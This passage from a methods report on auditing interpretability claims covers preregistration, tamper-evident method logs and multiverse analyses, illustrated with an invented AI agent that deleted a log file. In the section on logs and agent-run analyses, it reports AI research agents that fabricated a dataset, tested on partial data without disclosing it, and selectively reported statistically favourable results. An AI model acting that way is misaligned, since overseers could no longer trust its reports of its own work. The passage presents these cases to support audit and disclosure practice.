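A lender that wrote down in advance how it would select its reasons could show an examiner that it had followed its own rule. Researchers call this preregistration. Before they see any results, they make a dated record of their analysis plan that nobody can alter later. The practice is common in psychology but rare in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues do not require it, and they describe the preregistration workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 as small initiatives with few submissions.

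### What the plan has to fix

To investigate "why did the agent delete the file?", analysts must first choose a number to explain, such as a score for the agent's tendency to issue the delete command at a particular step. The plan should define that score, then list the methods, with the settings and baseline for each. In the log-file case, four correct procedures ranked the same three items differently, so the answer can still change if the plan leaves any of these choices open.

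Interpretability plans also need a rule for converting a method's output into a claim about causes, because that output may be a list of numbers, a circuit or a paragraph of text. Mahale, for example, wrote this rule as code and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

Richards (2026) gives an example of such a rule in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* The study used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and measured how much the space of activations twists around a point. Richards predicted more twisting in planes built from two features active at that point than in planes built from one active and one inactive feature. In the plan, Richards set the smallest difference that would matter and defined four possible verdicts. The verdict would be "corroborated" if the whole confidence interval lay above that threshold, "falsified"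 if it lay below, "inconclusive" if it straddled the threshold, and "undefined" if the comparison could not be made fairly.

The result was the opposite, with less twisting in the active planes, and Richards reported the prediction as falsified. A second prediction, about the order of three kinds of plane, was undefined because the three could not be compared at the same magnitude. Without "undefined" as a fourth verdict in the plan, Richards would have had to force an answer or invent a new category after seeing the data.

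The remaining entries cover conflicts between methods. Analysts should define which statements they will treat as incompatible. Otherwise, they can later describe the same two results as either conflicting or complementary. They should also name the test that will decide between the methods and the result that would make them abandon the conclusion they expect.

### A plan for the log-file case

The plan below is invented, like the case. It is for analysts who don't know how the agent's score works and expect to blame the cleanup sentences.

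| Entry | What the analysts commit to |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and score | The deletion score at the step where the agent issued the delete command |
| Methods and settings | Removing one item at a time, and exact Shapley values over all eight combinations of the three items |
| Baselines | The empty prompt for both methods. Shapley values against the company's ordinary prompt go in the report as the answer to a separate question: what was unusual about this prompt? |
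| Rule for naming causes | Name the item with the highest value, plus any item within half a point of it |
| What counts as a conflict | With the empty baseline, the two methods name no item in common |
| Deciding test | Remove each pair of items in turn. If one pair lowers the score by at least half a point more than any other, name it as the joint main cause. Otherwise, report the conflict as unresolved |
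| What would overturn the expected conclusion | Another pair lowers the score as much as the two cleanup sentences do, or more |

Removing either cleanup sentence alone lowers the score by 0, and removing the warning lowers it by 4, so the analysts name the warning under the removal method. The Shapley values are 5 for each cleanup sentence and 4 for the warning, so under that method they name both cleanup sentences. The two answers share no item, which is a conflict under the plan, so the analysts run the deciding test. Removing both cleanup sentences lowers the score from 14 to 4, a fall of 10. Removing the warning and one cleanup sentence lowers it by only 4, because the other cleanup sentence is still there. The analysts therefore report the cleanup sentences as the joint main cause, and explain that removing one item at a time missed them because either sentence alone has the same effect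 as both.

The half-point margin affects the outcome. With a margin of 2 points, the analysts would name all three items from the Shapley values. Both methods would then name the warning, so there would be no conflict and nobody would run the deciding test. An analyst who had already seen the numbers could pick either margin and defend it. The Shapley calculation also uses the scores for all eight combinations, so anyone who has run it can look up which comparison gives the answer they want and choose that as the test.

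A real agent's score would vary from run to run, so the plan would also have to specify the number of reruns and how to allow for chance. The preregistration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, named its main statistical test and divided the usual 5% error rate by 15 to allow for multiple comparisons.

### When the behaviour has already happened

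After an incident, analysts who already know that the agent deleted the file can still preregister an analysis if they have not seen its results. *Registered reports in forensic science* describes the same rule for existing data, where researchers submit their plan before they look at the data. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) preregistered an audit of AI evaluations that other researchers had already published, and reported that the data did not support one of their confirmatory hypotheses.

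If there are many transcripts, the analysts can set some aside unread, try whatever they like on the rest, write the plan, and then run it once on the transcripts they set aside. Near-identical transcripts should go in the same set, or the second set won't be an independent test. In *Evaluation Cards*, a framework for reporting AI evaluations, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) ask for a similar separation between pilot and held-out data, and for rules on what evaluators may revise after the pilot.

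An incident may leave only one transcript. Analysts can then get new ones by rerunning the agent on the recorded prompt, if the company has kept the same model and settings. Reruns show what the agent tends to do with that prompt, but they are weaker evidence about why it acted as it did during the incident.

Another safeguard is to keep the analysts from knowing which answer is convenient. In the log-file case, a colleague could relabel the three items A, B and C, run the methods and hand over only the numbers. The analyst would then decide whether an odd value is a bug, or whether a method needs more samples, without knowing who would benefit. This blinding is weak, because two items with identical values are probably the two cleanup sentences. Reuel et al. ask evaluators how they checked the quality of their blinding, and here the colleague could ask the analyst to guess which item is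 which. Relabelling doesn't help when a method outputs text about the items, but the company could then hire analysts who don't know who wrote each line of the prompt.

Investigators who know too little to write a full plan can register in stages. They might register the question and the score first, the methods and the conflict rule after exploring, and the deciding test once they know the methods conflict. At each stage they should record what they have already seen. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* includes a "foreknowledge statement", which discloses that when the researchers registered their plan on 9 May 2026, they had seen one model's overall accuracy on two benchmarks but had not broken the results down. But in the log-file case, registering the deciding test last would be too late, because the Shapley calculation would already have produced the scores for every pair.

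### Recording changes to the plan

Some changes to the plan are unavoidable. A tool may crash, or an empty prompt may leave the agent with nothing to do and so no score to measure. The most important thing about a change is how much the analysts knew when they made it. For each change, they should record the date, the reason and whether they had already seen the affected result, as Mahale did in a file that allowed additions but no edits. Reuel and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to timestamp and justify departures from the plan.

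Analysts need only record a change made before any results exist. Richards revised the design once to correct an error in its specification, using only data points reserved for piloting, and then froze the plan again. If the analysts have already seen the result, they should report the outcome under both the old plan and the new one. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of psychology studies. They dropped one class of hypotheses that they decided made the comparison unfair, explained why, and reported that the result hardly differed with and without those hypotheses.

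In the log-file case, the conflict with removal would disappear if the analysts switched to the ordinary prompt as the baseline after seeing the first Shapley values. The new baseline may be sensible, but readers need to see both sets of numbers and the date of the switch.

Software can catch unintended changes. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model, the researchers recorded a hash of every script. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash, and the researchers list later amendments in addenda.

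According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, journals that review plans in advance allow only minor changes, which an editor has to approve. In an incident investigation, an outside reviewer could approve changes to the plan.

### What existing AI standards ask

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. One criterion requires developers, at minimum, to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they preregistered how they would interpret the evidence, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the paper's example text, a developer gives two government AI institutes a list of five conditions before testing begins and commits to raising the model's risk tier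 if at least three are met.

The standard grades how well a developer reports its evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. Taken literally, it could give full credit to a developer that states it preregistered nothing, so readers should look at the answer as well as the grade.

The checklist by Reuel and colleagues, based on a review of 52 papers, includes an item on whether developers preregistered an evaluation's design before building it. It also calls for a second registration, before anyone runs the evaluation, covering the analysis plan, thresholds, decision rules and expected performance. The cards include only items likely to appear in published documents and leave these commitments to separate preregistration systems, so a complete card does not prove that a plan existed.

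Both standards concern evaluations, which measure how well or how safely a model performs. The falsification question applies almost unchanged to explanations, where it becomes "Which result would have made the analysts name a different cause?" Held-out data and dated deviations also carry over. The requirements on baselines do not, because in an evaluation "baseline" usually means the performance of humans or earlier models. A developer could meet all of these requirements without stating the baseline used for an attribution.

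The larger gap is that these standards don't cover conflicts between methods. Evaluators can often check a model's answers against a key, but they seldom have a key for why the model did something. Anyone adapting the standards to explanations would have to add entries for what counts as a conflict and how the analysts will try to settle it.

### Evidence from other fields

The strongest results come from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two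 ordinary papers and also found lower rates of support for the registered reports. In O'Mahony's smaller comparison of 12 papers of each type, only the ordinary papers showed signs that some researchers had invented hypotheses after seeing the results.

Differences like these don't show which set of papers is closer to the truth, since people may use registered reports to test riskier ideas. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples of the format, allows a rough check because much of the research it covers concerned extrasensory perception and psychokinesis. If such effects don't exist, about 5% of tests should still be significant by chance at the usual threshold. In the registered reports, 8.4% of tests (11 of 131) were significant, with an uncertainty range of 4.0% to 16.8%, which is compatible with chance. In the other papers, 28.4% (66 of 232) were significant, with a range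 of 21.5% to 36.4%, which is well above 5%.

Ordinary preregistration, where researchers file a plan that no journal reviews first, has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though (a median of 216 against 116), and more of them included an advance calculation of the sample size needed (55% against 23%). The researchers found no convincing evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking.

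That isn't evidence that preregistration has no effect. Their 99% confidence interval allows a true figure for the preregistered studies anywhere from roughly 55% to 79%. They also counted only the results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every test in the results section in the others. And researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

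Still, the contrast suggests that filing a plan does less than having someone review it and hold the researchers to it. Registered reports also remove editors' temptation to reject dull results, which accounts for some of the difference. But *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that reviewers of registered reports see both the plan and the final paper, so they can clearly spot deviations that may be harder to find with ordinary preregistration. In many of the medical reviews that Stefan and Schönbrodt mention, researchers changed the outcomes even after submitting a protocol.

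None of these studies covers interpretability. If the pattern holds there, a company that files a plan nobody reads will gain little from it beyond better preparation. An audit should have an assigned reviewer who reviews the plan before the analysis starts and compares it with the report at the end.

### Objections to planning

Interpretability researchers don't need to preregister exploratory work. They often don't know what to look for until they have found it, and a plan written too early could commit them to the wrong method. Registered reports allow unplanned analyses alongside the planned ones. Richards, for example, ran further diagnostics after the main experiment, reported them separately, and did not let them alter the verdict. Reviewers also don't seem to find planned work less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*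 describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They scored the registered reports much higher for rigour and no differently for novelty or creativity.

Exploratory findings become a problem when a report presents them as if they had been tested. *The Uptake of Preregistration* covers 2,006 sports science articles, 800 of which stated no hypothesis. Only 54 of those 800 described the work as exploratory or acknowledged that it had no formal hypothesis. An auditor who finds something unexpected with a new tool but has no fresh transcripts to test it on can still report the finding, as long as the report labels it exploratory and no decision relies on it alone.

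The other objection, that analysts can register a plan after a private trial run, is harder to answer because a hash doesn't prevent this. *What Does a Harness Repair?* reports that its third plan was frozen on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records the time. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is unchanged, but not when it was written. Gringras and Salahshoor state that they registered their study before posting the paper, but that doesn't show that they registered it before the analysis. Depositing the plan with an outside registry would establish the date, but nobody could tell whether a trial run still came first.

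A better safeguard is to prevent analysts from trying out their analysis on the test data before they register a plan. An outside custodian, such as an auditor or an insurer, could withhold some of the transcripts until the analysts have registered their plan. If anyone can run the model, someone other than the analysts could write new test prompts after registration.

Analysts who try the 20 independent analyses from the earlier example have a 64% chance of wrongly identifying the warning as the cause in at least one. If they register that analysis and run it on fresh transcripts, it has a 5% chance of giving the same wrong result, so the overall risk falls to about 3%.

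This calculation assumes that the mistake came from chance. Fresh transcripts don't help if the analysts picked a method or baseline because it always favours the answer they want. With the ordinary prompt as the baseline, the log-file agent's cleanup sentences score 0 however many new transcripts the custodian releases. The plan's reviewer has to catch that kind of choice by asking which other baselines the analysts could have defended and why they left them out.

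## Recording and disclosing every method tried

Besides the analysts' plan, a reviewer needs to know what they did, including the parts they left out. A method log is the complete record of the analyses they ran, including those that failed or found nothing.

Some evidence suggests that such records help expose selective reporting. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI model audit papers written by two automated research systems. One experiment used 200 projects, half of which selectively reported their best test results. From the paper alone, the auditor classified 53.5% of the projects correctly, barely better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 70% correctly. It caught 67% of the flawed projects, up from 32%, while false alarms rose only from 25% to 27%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the logs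 from that of the code.

### What counts as a method tried

Analysts should log anything they tried that could have influenced what they did next. Running the same method with two baselines makes two entries, because each changed setting is a new specification. A run that someone stops halfway because the numbers look odd also counts, since that person has already reacted to a result. Crashes count too, because if a tool fails on an empty prompt, the analysts may switch to a baseline that gives a different answer.

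Informal looks at the data are the easiest to forget to record. An analyst who skims the transcript and sees the agent report a full disk already favours an explanation before running any analysis.

Changes to the data belong in the log too. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, a research system called Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset to speed up its work. In another, it tested on only part of the data it had received. Neither paper disclosed this, and Luo and colleagues found out from the logs and code.

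Analysts don't need a separate entry for every typing error, and they can group exact repeats of one specification under a single entry as long as they count the repeats.

### What each entry records

The entry below is invented. It describes an analysis that the log-file investigators ran and then dropped.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, 14:20 |
| Question | Which item in the prompt raised the deletion score most? |
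| Specification | Start from the empty prompt, add one item at a time, and measure the score at the step where the agent issued the delete command |
| Output | 10 for each cleanup sentence, 4 for the warning |
| Statement it supports | The two cleanup sentences were the main causes |
| Planned? | No. The analysts had already seen the removal results and the Shapley values |
| Why dropped | The values add up to 24, but the full prompt raises the score by only 14 |

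If an AI agent ran the analysis, the specification should include the exact prompt it received. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues for disclosing such prompts in the same way as code and data.

Analysts should fill in the statement for dropped runs too, so that readers can check whether they dropped the inconvenient ones. Suppose six of 12 runs support the warning, six support the cleanup sentences, and the analysts drop the six that support the cleanup sentences. If they had picked six runs at random, the chance of picking exactly those would be 1 in 924. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a bug that affected all six, but readers should still look hard at the reasons for dropping them, even if each sounds sensible on its own.

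### A log that preserved changes of mind

In 2026, a researcher audited two models that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech, and kept a log that allowed additions but no edits. The researcher expected the models' internals to predict their errors better than their confidence did. Confidence looked poor in the original analysis, but that analysis covered only successful attacks. An attack succeeds only if it pushes the model's score to the wrong side, so confidence was bound to look poor in those cases. On one model's natural errors, the result reversed. Confidence scored 0.954 at predicting those errors and the best internal monitor scored 0.659, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

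Two other findings became weaker. A monitor scored 0.987 at telling attacked audio from untouched recordings, but only 0.851 when the harmless recordings had also been altered, for example by adding noise. The researcher had also found that a direction learned by a very accurate classifier had no causal effect on the model. After further tests at other points in both models, this held in only two of six valid cases.

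Someone who read only the conclusions would not know that the project began with the opposite expectation about confidence. The researcher said that keeping the log was probably the most useful methodological decision in the project. Readers still have to trust that the log is complete, because no one else kept it.

### The ten-item checklist for feature attribution

A log records which methods the analysts ran, but each method also needs a full description. For feature attribution, Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist, which they describe as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The last column below covers how each item helps when two methods conflict.

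| Item | What to report | Use in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output number to explain | Exposes methods that explain different numbers |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display | Exposes different units, or a display that hides opposite signs |
| 3 | The baseline | Exposes different comparisons, as in the two Shapley rows of the log-file case |
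| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Exposes different ways of filling the gap |
| 5 | The path, or the combinations of features used | Exposes the difference between removal and Shapley values |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has | Helps explain a conflict, for example why removal effects don't add up to 14 |
| 7 | Sample size, random seeds and approximation error | Mostly helps to repeat the analysis, though the error shows whether a gap could be noise |
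| 8 | Whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights or training labels | Can disqualify a method |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Can expose a method that conflicts with itself |
| 10 | Known failure modes that apply | Warns where another method might disagree |

The first five items are the most useful for exposing a conflict. The seeds and sample sizes in item 7, like the training details in item 1, mainly help others repeat the analysis.

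All ten checklist items describe a method whose result is already in the report, and none requires analysts to disclose what else they ran. One of Sarpong and Commey's filled-in examples is a SHAP analysis of a credit-risk model. It reports the 0.71 correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio and the rule used for absent features. Elsewhere, they warn that another common rule can produce a contradictory explanation when features are correlated. A lender could run SHAP with both rules, report only one result, and still complete the checklist.

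Item 9 has a similar gap because it requires only one measure of faithfulness, although the survey cites evidence that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranks last by another. Reports therefore need an eleventh item, the method log, which should cover the measures analysts tried as well as the methods.

### What circuits and activation readers need

The checklist leaves out methods that study a network's internals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists common pitfalls in this area and ways to check for them. The table below adapts these checks and adds the layer, text position and sampling details that activation readers need.

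| What to report | For a circuit | For an activation reader |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The prompts and the score | The layer, the position in the text and the version of the tool |
| Replacement | The corrupted prompts, or the values that stand in for a removed part | The same, for any test that removes or changes a feature |
| Choices during the search | The cut-off for keeping a connection, and how the search breaks ties | How the analysts chose examples and who or what wrote the labels |
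| Repeats | Results with other seeds and prompt formats | Whether an autoencoder trained with another seed finds the same feature, or how much the text varies between samples |
| Controls | The same search on a scrambled model | Labels produced from an untrained model |
| Omissions | Other circuits that perform as well, and backup paths | Cases where the concept is present but the feature does not activate |

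The score is especially important to disclose because it can change which parts of a model appear to matter. Lan and colleagues give an invented example of a study that claims to have found the parts of a model that flag possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce its results, but the study measures success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When they measure how much more likely the model is to say "urgent" than "non-urgent", several of the parts have little effect or the opposite effect. Suppose, for example, that each word starts with a probability of 20%, and restoring one part raises both to 40%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model is still equally likely to say either word.

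Lan and colleagues also built a small tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation meets ten guidelines for circuits. Their example met all but two, which call for testing different seeds and exploring ties in the search. A tie can decide which of two redundant paths ends up in the circuit, so this omission is useful to catch. But the tool checks only the written explanation, so it can't detect a run that the researchers left out.

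### Tracing each claim to its experiments

Lan and colleagues start from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a network had learned group operations, a topic from abstract algebra. A third study later found that both explanations were partly right, and that the two studies' methods made direct comparison impossible.

One proposal is a public platform for continuous reviewing, where researchers could post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results at any time, even after publication. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, a researcher re-tested a well-known circuit in the small model GPT-2 and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a comment on a forum post. Patterns that recur would become guidelines, which the community could keep revising.

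The platform would also link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, down to individual plots, and link those to whatever they depend on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. Researchers who disagreed about what a claim depends on could each build their own version of the graph of these links.

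The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on people taking part. It also suits published research better than a company's incident investigation, where outsiders may not be able to see the model. But anyone who keeps a method log can already trace claims by putting the relevant entry numbers beside each causal claim in the report. In the log-file case, the statement that the cleanup sentences were the joint main cause would point to the entry for the test that removed pairs of items, and that entry would point to the code that calculates the deletion score. If someone found a bug in that code, readers could see which claims it affects. They could also look for entries that no claim cites, which a selective report would omit.

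### Summarising the log for a reader

Few people will read hundreds of log entries, so the report should contain one table that covers every method. This one is invented, and has one row per specification:

| Method | Baseline | Planned? | Runs | Failed | Statement it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Empty prompt | Yes | 2 | 1 | The warning was the main cause |
| Shapley values | Empty prompt | Yes | 1 | 0 | The cleanup sentences were the main causes |
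| Remove two items | Empty prompt | Yes | 1 | 0 | The cleanup sentences were the joint main cause |
| Shapley values | Ordinary prompt | Yes | 1 | 0 | The warning was what was unusual about this prompt |
| Add one item | Empty prompt | No | 1 | 0 | The cleanup sentences were the main causes |
| Read the agent's reasoning text | None | No | 1 | 0 | The warning was the main cause |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | No | 3 | 3 | None (the tool ran out of memory) |

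Below the table, the analysts would give the totals (here, ten runs and four failures) and say where to find the full log. If there were many more specifications, they could combine rows that differ only in a minor setting, provided those rows support the same statement.

Researchers can attach the full log or deposit it with a third party. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, the researchers registered hashes of their files with OSF, a public research registry, at four milestones between 13 and 16 October 2026. The registrations stayed private until the first version of the paper appeared. Anyone can now check the released plan against the first hash, but only the researchers' private records show when the later follow-up work was done.

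### Whether anyone can verify the log

A dishonest analyst could delete an entry or never write it. Software can make deletion harder by linking the entries. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which concerns AI agents that test computer security, describes a standard way of doing this. Each entry $r_i$ gets a hash calculated from the entry together with the previous hash:

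$$h_i = H(r_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes an early entry, its hash no longer matches the rest of the chain. But a person who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so the analysts need to send the latest hash to an outside party from time to time. A rewritten chain won't match the outside party's copies.

The timing of log entries also matters. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), which used language models as observers, the software wrote to the log before and after every model call, so a call that crashed or was cancelled would still leave its first entry. But a good log proves little about the measurement itself. The study's records had no visible defects, yet its measurements failed the reliability thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

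*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes monitoring software that reports every run to an outside service, including failed and interrupted ones. The sealed record would show how many runs took place and how many the researchers kept. It would not include runs on a computer without the software. Investigators can partly prevent such runs by keeping the only copy of the model or the transcripts on a monitored machine.

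### When AI agents run the analyses

AI agents make undisclosed attempts a larger problem, but they also make it cheaper to record each attempt. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, including the log of every model it fitted. Human researchers rarely record everything they try and discard, whereas software can record all of an agent's steps. Someone has to set up that recording, because, as *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out, prompting an AI assistant leaves no auditable record by default.

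An agent's own summary is no substitute for a record of every method it tried. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, an agent running GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its reported analysis again when that analysis gave a significant result. On data from a well-known economics paper, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked statistically favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis.

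Gunsilius and colleagues measured this by resetting the agent and rerunning it on parts of the data, which nobody can do with a human analyst. An auditor could use similar reruns to check an agent's log. Their statistical correction requires valid p-values, which most interpretability methods don't produce, and it doesn't account for a person repeatedly revising the prompt after seeing results.

They also found that agents' own corrections for multiple tests didn't solve the problem, because the agents had chosen which tests to run after looking at the data. For the same reason, a reader who sees 20 runs in a summary table can't correct for multiple tests just by dividing an error rate by 20.

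### Costs and objections

Automatic logging takes little effort, but people still have to write down the reason for each decision. Some will put this off until the end, when they already know which answer they prefer, so a short reason written at the time is more useful than a polished one written later.

Companies will also object that a log reveals trade secrets, such as the wording of their prompts or how an unreleased tool works. They can give the full log to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the summary table with a hash of the log. If they have to redact the table, they should remove technical details before removing a method, its run count or the statement it supports. Legal protection for undisclosed tests may limit what some companies hand over, but their reports can still say that some tests were left out.

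A more serious objection is that listing weak methods gives them weight they don't deserve. In the summary table, three rows support the warning and three support the cleanup sentences, so a hurried reader might think the evidence is evenly split. But one of the three rows for the warning concerns a different question, and another relies on the agent's reasoning text, which can be incomplete. A company could also exploit the format by running ten minor variants of its preferred method.

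When a method is weak, analysts should explain the weakness beside its result. In the results table, they can mark methods that address a different question, group variants of the same method, and tell readers not to settle the conflict by counting how many rows agree. Settling it involves judging how much weight each method deserves, and readers can't check that judgement unless they know which methods the analysts rejected. Analysts who think a method is too weak to report should exclude it in the plan, before they run it. If they decide this only after seeing its result, the method should stay in the table, with the date of that decision.

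## Varying the settings and baselines

A method log covers the analyses that somebody ran. Readers also need to know whether other settings would have changed the answer, and analysts can find out only by trying them. This applies to preregistered analyses too, because a plan may commit the analysts to one baseline when others were just as reasonable.

### Changing one setting at a time

The check that takes the least work is a sensitivity analysis. Analysts start from a reference specification, usually the one in their plan, and change one choice at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

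In the log-file case, let the reference be Shapley values with the empty prompt as the baseline, applied to the deletion score at the step where the agent issued the delete command. The analysts could replace Shapley values with one of three other methods: removing one item from the full prompt, adding one item to the baseline, or removing two items. They could replace the empty prompt with the company's ordinary prompt, which contains the second cleanup sentence, or with a prompt that contains only the disk-full warning, which makes sense as a baseline if the disk is nearly always full. They could also take the score one step earlier, when the agent was drafting its commands. Suppose the cleanup sentences add 8 points at this earlier step instead of 10, and the warning adds 3 instead of 4.

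That makes seven runs, the reference run and six that each change one thing. In five of them, the cleanup sentences come out as the main cause. The warning comes out as the main cause in the other two, where the analysts either remove one item at a time or use the ordinary prompt as the baseline. Changing the score doesn't change the main cause.

Changing one choice at a time can't show how two choices interact. Switching to the ordinary prompt gives an answer, and so does removing two items at a time, but doing both does not. Removing the warning and either cleanup sentence leaves the other cleanup sentence in the prompt, so the score drops by 4 in both cases and no pair stands out.

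### Running every defensible combination

In a multiverse analysis, analysts run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. The approach comes from psychology. Gelman and colleagues proposed it under this name in 2016, when they re-analysed a study that linked women's fertility and relationship status to outcomes such as political attitudes (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*). They tried between 120 and 210 specifications. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), who brought the method into machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, report that the result depended heavily on the analysts' choices, particularly on who counted as single. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson had already posted a similar method, with its own way of plotting the results, in *Specification Curve* (2015).

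The first step is to list the options for every choice and give a source for each, such as a published study or a widely used software package. In *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) ask whether an analysis could pass peer review as the only one in the paper. They apply this test to whole combinations as well as single options, because two options that make sense separately may not work together. Analysts should preregister the list and record every combination they reject and why.

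The next step is to run the combinations. The log-file case has four methods, three baselines and two scores, which makes 24 specifications. A real investigation may have too many to run, but a random sample is often enough. A sample of 400 can usually be used to estimate the share of specifications that support a given statement to within 5 percentage points. Bell and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by using a statistical model of the results so far to pick the most informative specifications to try next. In one experiment of 96 trials, they found that the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, almost entirely determined which of two training algorithms performed better.

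A fixed rule then turns each output into a statement. For the log-file case, the analysts can keep the half-point rules from their plan, and name nothing if every value is 0 or no pair stands out. Mahale recommends publishing the rule as code rather than using a language model, whose own variation would mix with the variation under study.

The results are the same for both scores:

| Method | Empty prompt | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with only the warning |
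|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Warning | Warning | Nothing |
| Add one item | Cleanup sentences | Warning | Cleanup sentences |
| Shapley values | Cleanup sentences | Warning | Cleanup sentences |
| Remove two items | Cleanup sentences | Nothing | Cleanup sentences |

Larger grids need a plot, such as a specification curve. Its upper panel shows the result of every specification in order, and its lower panel marks the options that produced each result. When the results are statements, the analysts group them, so the upper panel becomes a set of steps whose widths show how common each statement is. For the log-file case, the steps would be 12, 8 and 4 specifications wide. In the lower panel, the marks for the ordinary prompt would all fall under "warning" or "nothing", while the marks for the two scores would be spread evenly under every step.

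Specification curves become hard to read as the grid grows. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, show one with 1,728 specifications in which readers can hardly connect a result to the choices behind it. The other common plot, a smooth curve of how often each result occurs, leaves out the choices. Linde and colleagues propose a decision tree that keeps only the most influential choices. For the log-file case, the tree would split on the baseline and the method and leave out the score.

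### The modal share and the flip rate

Two numbers summarise the grid. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that support the most common statement. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random support different statements. If *n* is the number of specifications behind a statement and *N* is the total, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

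The fraction is the chance that both specifications support the same statement. In the log-file case, 12 specifications name the cleanup sentences, 8 name the warning and 4 name nothing. The modal share is 12/24 = 0.50, and the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{12 \times 11 + 8 \times 7 + 4 \times 3}{24 \times 23} = 1 - \frac{200}{552} \approx 0.64$$

Two analysts who each picked a specification at random would therefore disagree 64% of the time.

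Analysts can find which choice causes most of the disagreement by comparing only specifications that share a setting. The baseline is the first thing to look at, because the flip rate falls most, to 43%, among pairs with the same baseline. It falls only to 53% among pairs with the same method. Among pairs with the same score, it rises slightly, to 67%, because this comparison leaves out the 12 pairs that differ only in the score and always agree.

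Both numbers also depend on how analysts treat specifications that produce no answer. Dropping the four such specifications here would raise the modal share to 0.60 and lower the flip rate to 0.51. A report should state how many there are and whether the totals include them.

### A multiverse for circuit discovery

In August 2026, Mahale applied this procedure to circuit discovery in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Mahale's preregistered grid covered seven choices: the objective that guides the search, what replaces an ablated part, where the corrupted prompts come from, the score used to judge a circuit, the threshold that sets its size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Each option came from a published implementation.

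The plan contained 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim about which layers the circuit mainly used and how large it was.

Nine different claims appeared. The flip rate was 73.2% (uncertainty range 72.5% to 73.8%); with nine claims, it could not have exceeded about 89%. The most common claim was the broad circuit in the early layers, with a modal share of 41.1%. When the claims are grouped by layer alone, 47.9% of the specifications pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to the middle. Two analysts with the same model and tool could therefore easily give a regulator contradictory accounts of where the behaviour arises.

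The failed runs affect these figures. Nearly every specification that scored circuits by comprehensiveness produced a claim, but 78% of those that used sufficiency did not. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the claims but only 25% of the grid. If failures counted as a tenth result, "no circuit" would be the most common at 52%, and the flip rate would be about 67%.

Mahale then tested how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same setting:

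| What the two specifications share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
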